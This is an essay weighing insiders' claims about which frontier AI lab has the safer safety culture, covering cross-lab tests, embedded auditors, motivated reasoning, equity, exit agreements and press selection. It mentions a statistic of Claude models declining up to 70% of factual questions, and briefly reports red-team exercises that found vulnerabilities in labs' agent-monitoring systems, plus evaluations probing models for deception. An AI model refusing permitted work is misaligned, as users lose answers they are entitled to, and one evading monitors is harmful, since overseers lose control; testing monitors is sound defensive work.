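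In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models on most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and bioweapons. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one factual accuracy test, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and got more wrong.

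The tests do reveal something about culture. Both companies let a competitor publish unflattering findings about their products, and Anthropic published a result in which a rival's model did better than its own. The choice of tests also shows what each lab's researchers worry about. But the testers used models that were already on sale, through the same interface as paying developers. If GPT-4.1 gives dangerous advice, prompting it can't show whether OpenAI missed the problem or saw it and judged it tolerable.

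### What auditors would need to see

Outside assessors working inside a lab could in principle assess its safety culture. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, argues that auditors should examine a company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions, instead of testing one model at a time. It would give them secure access to model internals, training processes, computing allocations, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the scope of the audit. The last three bear most on culture. Computing allocations would show how much a lab gives its safety researchers when everyone wants more, and governance records would show who objected to a launch and what happened next. Interviews would let auditors compare the engineers' account with the managers', which NASA did not do until after the accident.

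The proposal grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more fully. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The proposal describes the top two levels as infeasible for now and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. It also recommends periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as safety culture. Some of its authors work at Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which now do this sort of assessment, so they have an interest in the proposal as well as unusual experience of what companies withhold.

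Anthropic's arrangement comes closest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and company equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, but it decides what information falls into them. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

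Outside evaluation may close that gap only for the evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it listed important evidence that it could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might differ. This is much better than trusting Anthropic's judgement alone, but an employee of a rival lab who reads the assessment learns METR's conclusions and little about what Anthropic is like inside.

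OpenAI has given its four assessors narrower questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of whether the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's examples of the access it will provide, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible, but not governance records or computing budgets.

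Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz also quotes, are another obstacle to studying culture. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule makes some sense for technical claims, which an assessor can check against logs. But if an engineer said that people on the team had stopped raising concerns because it harms their careers, no log would confirm it, and OpenAI would have to attest to a complaint against itself before Apollo could publish it.

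Even Apollo's narrower work on model behaviour may be in difficulty. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might leave it unable to answer its main questions. Apollo has the right to discuss the pilot's limits in public, an advantage over an ordinary employee, who could hardly announce that they had lost access to a project. It seems fair to say, as Mowshowitz does, that OpenAI deserves credit for starting voluntarily with good partners, but that the pilot falls short of the "employee-level" access Sam Altman had promised.

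### Could one evaluator compare the labs?

METR has now been inside several labs and is better placed than almost anyone to compare them, but in its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI it "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". Companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, and could have details redacted or made anonymous. METR depends on good relations with the companies and acknowledged that this sometimes affected its judgement calls. For example, it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these constraints makes the report more trustworthy. But if anyone at METR has compared the four labs, the comparison has not been published.

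Two smaller exercises come closer to a like-for-like test. METR's list of its work includes a three-week attempt to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, reported in March 2026. It also includes a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, reported in October, in which someone from Redwood Research took part. Both found several new vulnerabilities, but the number found doesn't show which company did better, because the systems, testers and dates differed. How quickly each company fixed the vulnerabilities, and whether it blamed anyone for them, would be better evidence of its culture.

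The labs have also given assessors little to compare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the danger of losing control of AI, but her point applies even more to culture, where labs typically claim to take safety very seriously.

Government could impose common terms of access. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a draft US law, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. They also report that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for leading developers to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors get different access at each company, their reports will be as hard to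 compare as the insiders' remarks.

### Detailed knowledge of one lab, an impression of the other

For now, a typical insider compares detailed but partial knowledge of their own lab with a public impression of another. A rough calculation shows how much their limited knowledge of the rival matters. Suppose an engineer can score their own lab on a ten-point scale with a typical error of 1 point, and the rival with a typical error of 3. If the two errors are independent, the typical error of the difference is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 points. Even perfect knowledge of their own lab would only reduce this to 3. Learning enough about the rival to cut that error from 3 points to 2 would reduce it to about 2.2.

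This uneven view may also bias the comparison, though the direction isn't obvious. The engineer sees quarrels and near misses at home that never reach the press, which could make a fairly careful lab look worse than a rival known mainly through its polished reports. But the engineer also sees caution that goes unpublicized, such as a manager delaying a launch for a week to repeat a test. That could make the engineer's lab look more careful than a rival that did the same thing more often without telling anyone.

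## How do loyalty and money colour the comparison?

Someone who knows a rival lab mainly from its publications and from gossip can easily believe what suits them. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people weigh evidence to favour the conclusion they want. AI labs pay their staff partly in shares, so money is an obvious motive. A less obvious one is conscience, because many people joined these companies to make a dangerous technology safer and would hate to learn that they had done the opposite.

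### Why a lab might need its rivals to be worse

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and quit around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (published 26 November 2026, updated 1 December), he explains why he thinks the company has a stake in distrusting its competitors.

Zarkesh starts from Anthropic's founding premise, which he considers sincere, that the world is better off if the people who build artificial general intelligence understand its risks and will make sacrifices to avoid them. Anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good then has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. This makes it easier to excuse compromises on safety that help it keep up, and Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it seemed to win approval for anything that risked falling behind. But the excuse depends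 on the rivals being worse. The more charitably Anthropic views them, he writes, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". He worries that this gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors' intentions, especially those of OpenAI and Sam Altman.

Zarkesh thinks the same thing happens inside individual employees. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, so thinking better of others makes them feel worse about themselves. It is also hard to notice a bias that all your clever, well-meaning colleagues share. He writes that he did not realise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), adds that he described the company's culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there.

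As evidence, Zarkesh describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. Later it wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it saw progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He also mentions safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure, including a commitment in its safety framework. This history fits his theory, but the need for revenue alone might have led to the same changes, even if no one had thought worse of OpenAI.

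His other example is more relevant. OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs normally keep these figures secret, and Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch". According to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), Dario Amodei published a 4,033-word essay on pacing AI development the next day and gave OpenAI's disclosure one appreciative sentence. Zarkesh found this dismissive. It may have been, but an essay that long was presumably almost finished when OpenAI made its announcement. Zarkesh also concedes that OpenAI may favour a limit based on perplexity because it would suit OpenAI, and that perplexity is only a very rough guide to the harm a model can do. A fair-minded rival could have been lukewarm for those reasons.

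In his letter, Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices", such as admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He thinks Amodei cares immensely about the world. According to IT之家, he also says that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI has historical reasons. That distrust can be convenient for Anthropic and still be correct. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they distrusted its leaders before they had a company to justify.

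Zarkesh is one person looking back, and he can report only his own motives directly. Jacob Coxon's account partly supports him, since Coxon also described a belief at Anthropic that nobody else would act responsibly. But Coxon did not say his colleagues held this belief because they needed it.

新智元's account of the letter does not include a reply from Anthropic. In late November, a spokesperson gave Nolan the company's usual defence, that it seeks a "race to the top" in which it makes companies compete on safety by showing that careful AI development can succeed commercially. This argument requires a fairly favourable view of rivals, because it fails if they won't follow a good example. Zarkesh's mechanism therefore threatens only the other justification for Anthropic's work, that someone worse would otherwise lead. The strength of the incentive depends on which justification the staff rely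 on. Zarkesh no longer thinks that the case for Anthropic has to rest on a low opinion of its competitors.

Similar reasoning could arise at any lab. OpenAI's founders included people who feared what Google would do with powerful AI. An OpenAI researcher who cares about safety and concedes that Anthropic is more careful has to explain, at least privately, why they haven't moved there. The pressure to justify staying is probably strongest at a lab whose staff joined because they thought it was the most careful, and weaker where they came to build products.

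Loyalty doesn't always produce hostility to competitors, either. In February 2026, when the US Department of War was pressuring Anthropic, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter supporting the company. They accused the government of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026). But they were defending a position they wanted all the companies to hold, which is easier than admitting that a competitor runs a safer lab than your own.

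### Hospitals that are all better than typical

Zarkesh's theory builds on the common tendency of people in ordinary workplaces to define themselves partly through the organisation they belong to. Researchers call this organisational identification. A questionnaire that Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published in 1992 measures it by asking, for example, whether criticism of the organisation feels like a personal insult, and whether the person says "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. Someone who scores highly has a reason to think well of the organisation even if they own no part of it.

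Testing whether such people misjudge how their organisation compares with others requires an independent measure of the truth. AI labs have no such measure for safety culture, but American hospitals have published scores for quality of care. Jha and Epstein's *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (2010) surveyed the chairs of nonprofit hospital boards. According to HealthLeaders Media's *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern* (2009), the researchers drew a random sample of 1,000 from 3,410 hospitals with 2007 scores for treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, including extra hospitals from the best and worst tenths. Replies came from 722 chairs.

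The chairs compared their hospital's performance with that of a typical US hospital. At 66% of hospitals they called it better or much better, and at only 1% they called it worse, according to a passage from the study quoted in *Blindfolds on?* (2015). Chairs of low-performing hospitals were almost as likely to say theirs was better (58%), and none said theirs was worse.

Nobody owns shares in a nonprofit hospital, so equity isn't necessary to produce this much self-flattery, and loyalty may not be either. In *Welcome to Lake Wobegon!* (2009), the nurse Barbara Olson urged readers not to see the chairs' answers as nefarious. She pointed to illusory superiority, people's general tendency to overrate themselves relative to others, and thought it was worst among those who know least about the skill in question. Only about a third of the chairs had received formal training in measuring clinical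 quality. Bismark and colleagues got a similar result from 233 board members in Victoria, Australia, and suggested that boards either lacked reliable information about other hospitals or didn't use what they had.

A later survey in England suggests that ignorance isn't the full explanation. Jha and colleagues heard from 132 of 171 board chairs, who had more expertise in quality of care than the American chairs and spent more time on it. They too greatly overestimated their hospitals. However, their expertise in quality doesn't mean they knew how other hospitals were doing.

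Executives closer to daily operations also err mostly in one direction. *Alignment Between Objective and Subjective Assessments of Health System Performance* (2021), by Khodyakov, Buttorff and colleagues, compares the opinions of 138 senior executives interviewed at 24 American health systems with measured clinical performance. The opinions and measurements disagreed in 14 cases, and the executives were too modest in only two of them, according to Burda. When asked to explain their high marks, the executives mentioned things like strong finances, satisfied customers, good leadership and how they compared with local competitors. People at AI labs could easily do the same. An engineer who admires the chief executive and finds colleagues thoughtful may call the lab safe without having seen how it handles a failed test.

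### What Google's employees bet on

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong. In 2005, some Google employees set up internal prediction markets that gave their colleagues at least a small reward for accurate forecasts. Participants traded contracts that paid out if a stated event happened, such as a product launching on time, so a contract's price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. The money was artificial, but every quarter Google converted winnings into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total.

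Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, analysed the trades of 1,463 Google employees from 2005 to 2007. In 157 of 270 markets, they could tell which outcome was better for Google. Overall, traders overpriced the good outcomes by 10 percentage points. In markets with two outcomes, the better one traded at an average of 46% but paid out 26 points less, which implies that it came true for only about 20% of the trades. Traders were too optimistic only on the two kinds of question whose outcomes the company controlled most directly.

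In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that new employees were more optimistic than colleagues who had been at the company longer. If AI labs are similar, rapid hiring will keep adding optimistic employees. Members of a project's team and their friends, who made 10% of the trades, also tended to bet on good news about the project. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. This suggests asking experienced engineers who work nearby about a lab's safety tests, as well as the people who run them, because these engineers can understand the work and have less of their reputation at stake.

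Opinions also spread among people who sit near each other. Cowgill and colleagues found that Google employees who shared an office made the most similar bets, while the bets of people on different floors of one building were no more alike than those of people in different cities. Google moved its staff to new desks about every 90 days, so the researchers could rule out that like-minded people had chosen to sit together. Five members of one safety team who all distrust a rival lab may therefore hold something closer to one shared opinion than five independent ones.

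The markets also give some grounds for hope. Google's staff bet so heavily against a hiring goal the company had missed for six quarters in a row that a senior executive joked about being outraged by "the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Loyal people can evidently be harsh when asked a precise question. The optimism also disappeared by the end of the period, as traders gained experience and the less skilled ones traded less. But every question in these markets had a definite answer within three months, and an OpenAI engineer who underestimates Anthropic's safety culture gets no such correction. Google's traders were also judging only their own company's prospects, so their optimism is evidence of bias about one's own lab, not against a rival.

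### Shares

Cowgill and colleagues found that Google employees trading in the company's internal prediction markets were significantly more optimistic on days when Google's share price rose, and just afterwards, even though they were betting for raffle tickets. They may have felt richer or just been in a good mood about the company. Either way, the finding suggests that a rising share price can affect employees' judgement of unrelated questions.

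Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, giving its employees a daily share price. Nolan reports that its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had fallen towards $1 trillion by 28 November. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at that first close would have lost roughly $400,000 in nine days. Employees with that much at stake would find it hard to be indifferent to bad news about the company.

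One engineer's remark will hardly move the share price of a trillion-dollar company, so few employees have a financial reason to lie about safety. Equity is more likely to affect what they want to be true. Some have pledged part of their shares to charity, which makes greed a less plausible motive, but they still want those shares to be worth more.

Equity doesn't bias employees' safety comparisons equally at every lab. Anthropic markets itself partly on safety, and Daniela Amodei stressed its "safety-first" culture on stage at the Nasdaq on the day of the listing. Employees who hold its shares and call it the careful lab are therefore also making a claim about its product. Employees with shares in a company that has no such reputation may have more to gain from the belief that its rivals' safety work is mostly for show. Both groups would be biased in favour of their own lab, but a survey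 that asked only which lab was safer might detect the first bias and miss the second. People who have changed jobs may hold shares in two competing labs, which would make their financial interest hard to guess from their current employer.

### What critics stand to gain

Critics have interests too. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI and then went to work for a competitor. Steven Adler's standards body, Guidelight, will have more influence if people distrust what the companies say about themselves. Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public. More than 100 people there demanded a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI. Campaigns reward strong claims, and someone who has made one to a crowd will find it awkward to qualify later.

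However, Coxon gave up his job in September and joined the protest in November, so his belief can't have come from the campaign. It is reasonable to think he campaigns because he is worried. The campaign may still affect how he interprets what he learns from now on.

Zarkesh has no obvious new employer to please, but anyone who leaves a prestigious job for reasons of conscience has a motive to believe those reasons were good. In the three months after he quit, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and became more convinced of some of his doubts. He sees this as escaping a bubble, but by his own theory it could also be motivated reasoning in the other direction, because leaving is easier to live with if Anthropic does harm. Some of the people he talked to worked for companies he had come to think Anthropic judged too harshly, and they presumably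 did not argue Anthropic's side. He may still be right, but he can't settle the matter by reporting that his views changed after he left.

### How much should a remark change your mind?

A listener can allow for loyalty with some arithmetic. Suppose you think it equally likely that an insider's lab is safer than a certain rival and that it isn't. Suppose also that loyal employees, when asked, say "ours is safer" 95% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false, and otherwise say the opposite. Bayes' rule tells you how to update:

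> new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

In a hypothetical group of 200 such employees, 100 work at labs that really are safer than the rival and 100 at labs that aren't. Of the first 100, 95 would praise their own lab, as would 80 of the second. Praise would therefore be right in 95 of 175 cases, which raises the probability that the employee's lab is safer from 50% to about 54%. Of the 25 employees who would say the rival is safer, five work at the safer lab, so that statement lowers the probability to 20%.

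The percentages are invented, but real ones from the hospital survey suggest that praise is just as uninformative. A random hospital has a 10% chance of being in the worst tenth. If its chair says it is better than typical, that chance falls only to 10% × 58/66, or about 8.8%.

In the invented example, it would take about eight employees praising their own lab to cancel out one who called the rival safer, if they all formed their opinions independently. Praise from ten such employees would raise the probability that their lab is safer from 50% to about 85%. If all ten had picked up the view from the same lunch conversation, their praise would count as one opinion and raise the probability only to 54%.

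The same reasoning applies to critics. A disillusioned former employee might call their old lab less safe than a rival 90% of the time if that were true and 70% of the time if it weren't. If we started at 50%, this criticism would raise the probability that the old lab is less safe to only about 56%. If the same person called the old lab safer, the probability that it is safer would rise to 75%. By this logic, the most informative parts of Zarkesh's letter may be the passages where he credits Anthropic's sacrifices.

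American courts have long applied the same idea. They generally exclude hearsay, but admit some statements so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. In September 2026 Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that for the first time he was asking himself "if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot. He posted this hours before Coxon's resignation, while he still worked at OpenAI, which was itself moving fast. His post is therefore better evidence of real unease inside OpenAI than the same words from a competitor would have been.

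The rule fails when a statement only appears to go against the speaker's interests. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But US regulators require companies to disclose risks before they go public (Fortune, 2026), and investors can sue over a risk that a company left out. Such a warning also advertises how powerful the technology is. Calls for regulation can be self-serving too. Zarkesh expects every lab's preferences about regulation to reflect its competitive interests to some degree.

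It also fails when some speakers would criticise their lab regardless of the facts. If one employee in ten has a grudge and always calls the rival safer, while the rest behave as in the first example, hearing "the rival is safer" lowers the probability that the speaker's own lab is safer only to about 34%, instead of 20%. A sincere admission can also come from someone who knows very little about the rival.

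The same admission is also harder to make at some labs than at others. In his interview with TIME, Coxon described open debate about the risks at Anthropic and more guarded colleagues at OpenAI. If he is right, an Anthropic employee who says that AI might kill everyone risks little disapproval from colleagues. Saying so takes more nerve at OpenAI, so a listener should learn more from hearing it from an employee there. An Anthropic employee would risk more disapproval by saying that OpenAI can be trusted.

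## Who speaks, and who is never heard?

Most insiders never say anything in public, which would still be a problem even if a listener could correct for every speaker's loyalty, grudges and company shares. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people we hear from differ systematically from those we don't. It can enter when a lab hires, when its staff decide whether to stay and whether to speak, and when journalists choose whom to quote.

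### Hiring

AI labs try to recruit people who believe in their mission. While Meta was hiring away OpenAI's researchers in 2025, Sam Altman told them in a memo that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". According to Parekh, in *AI*, Anthropic's chief executive now has the same worry about his own hiring. But the labs' missions differ. Many people joined Anthropic because they thought it would be careful. A former DeepMind engineer says in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab".

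Suppose that 2,000 researchers are evenly divided over which of two labs is safer, and that each joins the one they think safer. Everyone at both labs will say "ours is safer", although none of them has learned anything on the job, and a poll of both labs will come out even. Now suppose that researchers still join the first lab for its reputation for safety, but join the second for its pay and products, and that the second lab's staff are evenly divided over which lab is safer. All 1,000 people at the first lab and 500 of the 1,000 at the second will name the first lab, which wins the poll by 75% to 25%.

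Hiring therefore biases comparisons in favour of whichever lab is known for safety, which at present mostly means Anthropic. But recruits who fear AI also hold their own lab to a higher standard, which makes what they say about it less favourable. Both effects have probably weakened as the companies have grown. SignalFire (2026) finds that the labs increasingly resemble big technology companies, with large sales, finance and legal departments. People who join to sell software have presumably thought less about which lab is safest.

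### Staying

The best-known figures on staff retention are old. SignalFire (2025) found from LinkedIn profiles that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, against 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta as a whole. These people joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire left out xAI because the company was too new, and its 2026 report gives no retention rates by lab.

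The most recent data come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. SignalFire's 2025 ratios for engineers, which OODA Loop quotes, put the companies in the same order but much closer together, with 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. Anthropic's ratio is almost four times OpenAI's in Zeki's data but only about a quarter higher in SignalFire's.

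Such ratios also combine departures with growth. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100, and one hires 2,200 while the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2, although the same number of people left. Zeki's growth rates allow a crude correction. Growth equals hires minus departures, so the share of staff who leave is the growth rate divided by one less than the ratio. Zeki puts average annual growth in these roles since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If those rates also held in 2025, departures came to about 7% of the year's starting headcount at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI.

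These departures are not good evidence of which lab employees consider safer. Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons why colleagues were leaving, including cash offers from rivals, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the chance to get shares in companies about to go public, but safety was not among them. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta.

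Still, when worried people do leave, they change which views are heard. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 300 are worried about safety. If half of the worried people quit and everyone else stays, a survey of the remaining 850 will find 18% worried instead of 30%. The lab will seem to have improved only because worried people left. There will also be 150 more former employees who can criticise it. High turnover therefore tends to make a lab look better in surveys of current staff and worse in the newspapers, and OpenAI's figures suggest that it is more exposed to both effects than Anthropic.

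### Speaking

Whether worried people say anything in public depends on what it would cost them, and the cost varies from lab to lab. The number of critics is a product:

> public critics = staff × share who are worried × share of the worried who speak

Suppose Lab A and Lab B each have 1,000 staff. At Lab A, 300 people are worried and 2% of them leave and speak out, which gives 6 critics. At Lab B, only 100 are worried, but 10% of them leave and speak out, giving 10 critics. A newspaper reader who counted critics would conclude that Lab B has the worse safety culture, although Lab A has three times as many worried people. To correct the ranking, the reader would need to know that worried staff at Lab B are five times as likely to leave and speak out.

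With so few critics, luck matters too. If each worried person decides independently whether to speak up, Lab A will produce at least as many critics as Lab B about one time in five.

OpenAI's former exit agreements show how a company can reduce the share of insiders who speak. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused to sign in 2024. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who raise concerns, says his refusal put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. According to a forum post it cites, more than 500 former employees had signed lifetime agreements, and only five had publicly confirmed their release. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher terms.

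Kokotajlo was willing to risk 85% of his family's wealth, which makes him an atypical worried employee. He may have been unusually brave or unusually alarmed, and his case can't tell us how many colleagues held a milder version of his view and signed the agreements. While the agreements stayed secret, they made OpenAI look better than a lab that let its former employees talk. Once they were exposed, the effect probably reversed, because the agreements themselves became a well-known complaint about the company.

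In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Its thirteen signatories argued that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", according to The Hill, and asked the labs to drop any contract that forbids criticism about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former OpenAI employees among them and two from Google DeepMind.

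The fivefold difference in signatories between OpenAI and DeepMind may not reflect an equal difference in safety culture, because OpenAI's staff had just learned about the exit agreements and the organisers presumably approached people they knew. The names are more informative than the totals. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, and AIWI's list of the others implies that all six were from OpenAI. Nobody still working at OpenAI signed by name, whereas Neel Nanda did so while employed at DeepMind. One person is very little evidence, but the contrast is consistent with speaking out being riskier at OpenAI at that time.

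The letter also contained few specific charges. Platformer found only one in the accompanying New York Times interview with Kokotajlo, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have said no more because of confidentiality agreements, or because they had nothing more to report. Outsiders can't tell which, and a company that restricts what its staff can say has little ground to object if people suspect the agreements.

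Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta, however, has enforced one, securing an order to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from disparaging the company. The British MP Louise Haigh said Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must keep to it. Her dispute is about Facebook rather than AI, but an AI researcher thinking of criticising Meta would surely take note of it. So if fewer insiders publicly criticised Meta than Anthropic, that would be weak evidence that Meta's staff are more satisfied.

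### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law with protections for AI whistleblowers, according to AIWI. The Future of Life Institute says it covers reports that a company has violated the law, and disclosures of specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. The US National Labor Relations Board has ruled some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal for being too broad. The EU's code of practice for AI lists annual reminders about whistleblower protection as an example of a healthy risk culture.

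These rules should help a safety engineer who has seen a lab skip a required test. They do much less for someone who wants to tell a reporter that the atmosphere has changed or that a rival is more careful, because neither remark describes a violation or a specific danger. Laws also can't easily stop other companies from quietly deciding not to hire a known critic.

Such a law may help comparisons most by applying to several labs at once. If worried people at Lab A and Lab B were equally likely to speak, the lab with more worried people would have more critics, apart from chance. If 2% of them spoke at each lab, Lab A would have 6 critics and Lab B would have 2. So a law that made speaking equally safe everywhere would improve comparisons even if most people still kept quiet.

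Employers can also deter people from speaking by tracing leaks. AIWI reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press. Companies are entitled to protect their secrets, and leaking a model design does nothing for safety. But an employee who wants to describe a rushed safety test can't know whether their employer would use such a tool to trace that leak too.

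### Whom the press quotes

Journalists also influence which insiders are heard. The Platformer article's author admits to being "naturally sympathetic" to insiders who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, because journalism often serves a similar purpose. The same article notes that most OpenAI employees seemed content after Altman's return in 2023, and that the vast majority had threatened to quit without him. Contented engineers rarely contact reporters, and their satisfaction makes a weak story. Press coverage therefore makes every lab look worse than it is, but this effect is probably strongest for famous labs. A lab that advertises its carefulness may also attract extra scrutiny, because its lapses make it look hypocritical.

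AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Of those 22, 16 involved insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI accounts for six of those 16 and xAI for five. AIWI drew on public sources, so a complaint that no journalist took up was unlikely to appear.

The cases are also too different to count equally, yet each adds one to a company's total. In one, more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for xAI said that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. If true, that would be a serious failure by the lab. In another, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the company's engineers voiced concern. That case is mainly about what a customer wanted from the lab.

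A lack of public reports is even harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowers, retaliation or internal leaks at the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Z.ai. Few people would infer that the two labs have healthier safety cultures than OpenAI, because their staff may face greater risks in speaking out and Western reporters may have fewer contacts there. The same caution applies to the institute's report of no known whistleblower incidents at Anthropic in the second half of 2025.

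### Anonymous sources

Journalists can make speaking less risky for insiders by withholding their names. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Several employees of frontier AI companies said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some insiders thought training should stop altogether.

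With that many sources, Axios is unlikely to have mistaken one disgruntled person's view for a widespread one. The companies did not dismiss the concerns either. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The story is much less useful for comparing the two labs. Axios does not attribute its main findings to either company, and some of its sources work at neither. Twenty sources from one lab and five from the other would suggest something different from an even split, though that might only reflect whom the reporter knew. LinkedIn listed about 16,000 employees at the two companies in July, so 25 sources would be about one in 640 even if all of them worked there. A reporter could improve on this without exposing anyone by stating how many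 people they approached at each lab, how many agreed to talk and how many were worried.

Anonymous reports are more useful when they contain details that someone could check at every lab, rather than general complaints such as "executives are out of touch." In April 2025, insiders disclosed that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days, and that it had run some tests on earlier versions rather than the ones it released. An auditor could ask Google or Anthropic for the same dates and versions.

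### Signatures

Unlike anonymous stories, mass letters list their signatories and those signatories' employers. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), when it had 1,134 signatories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatories by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

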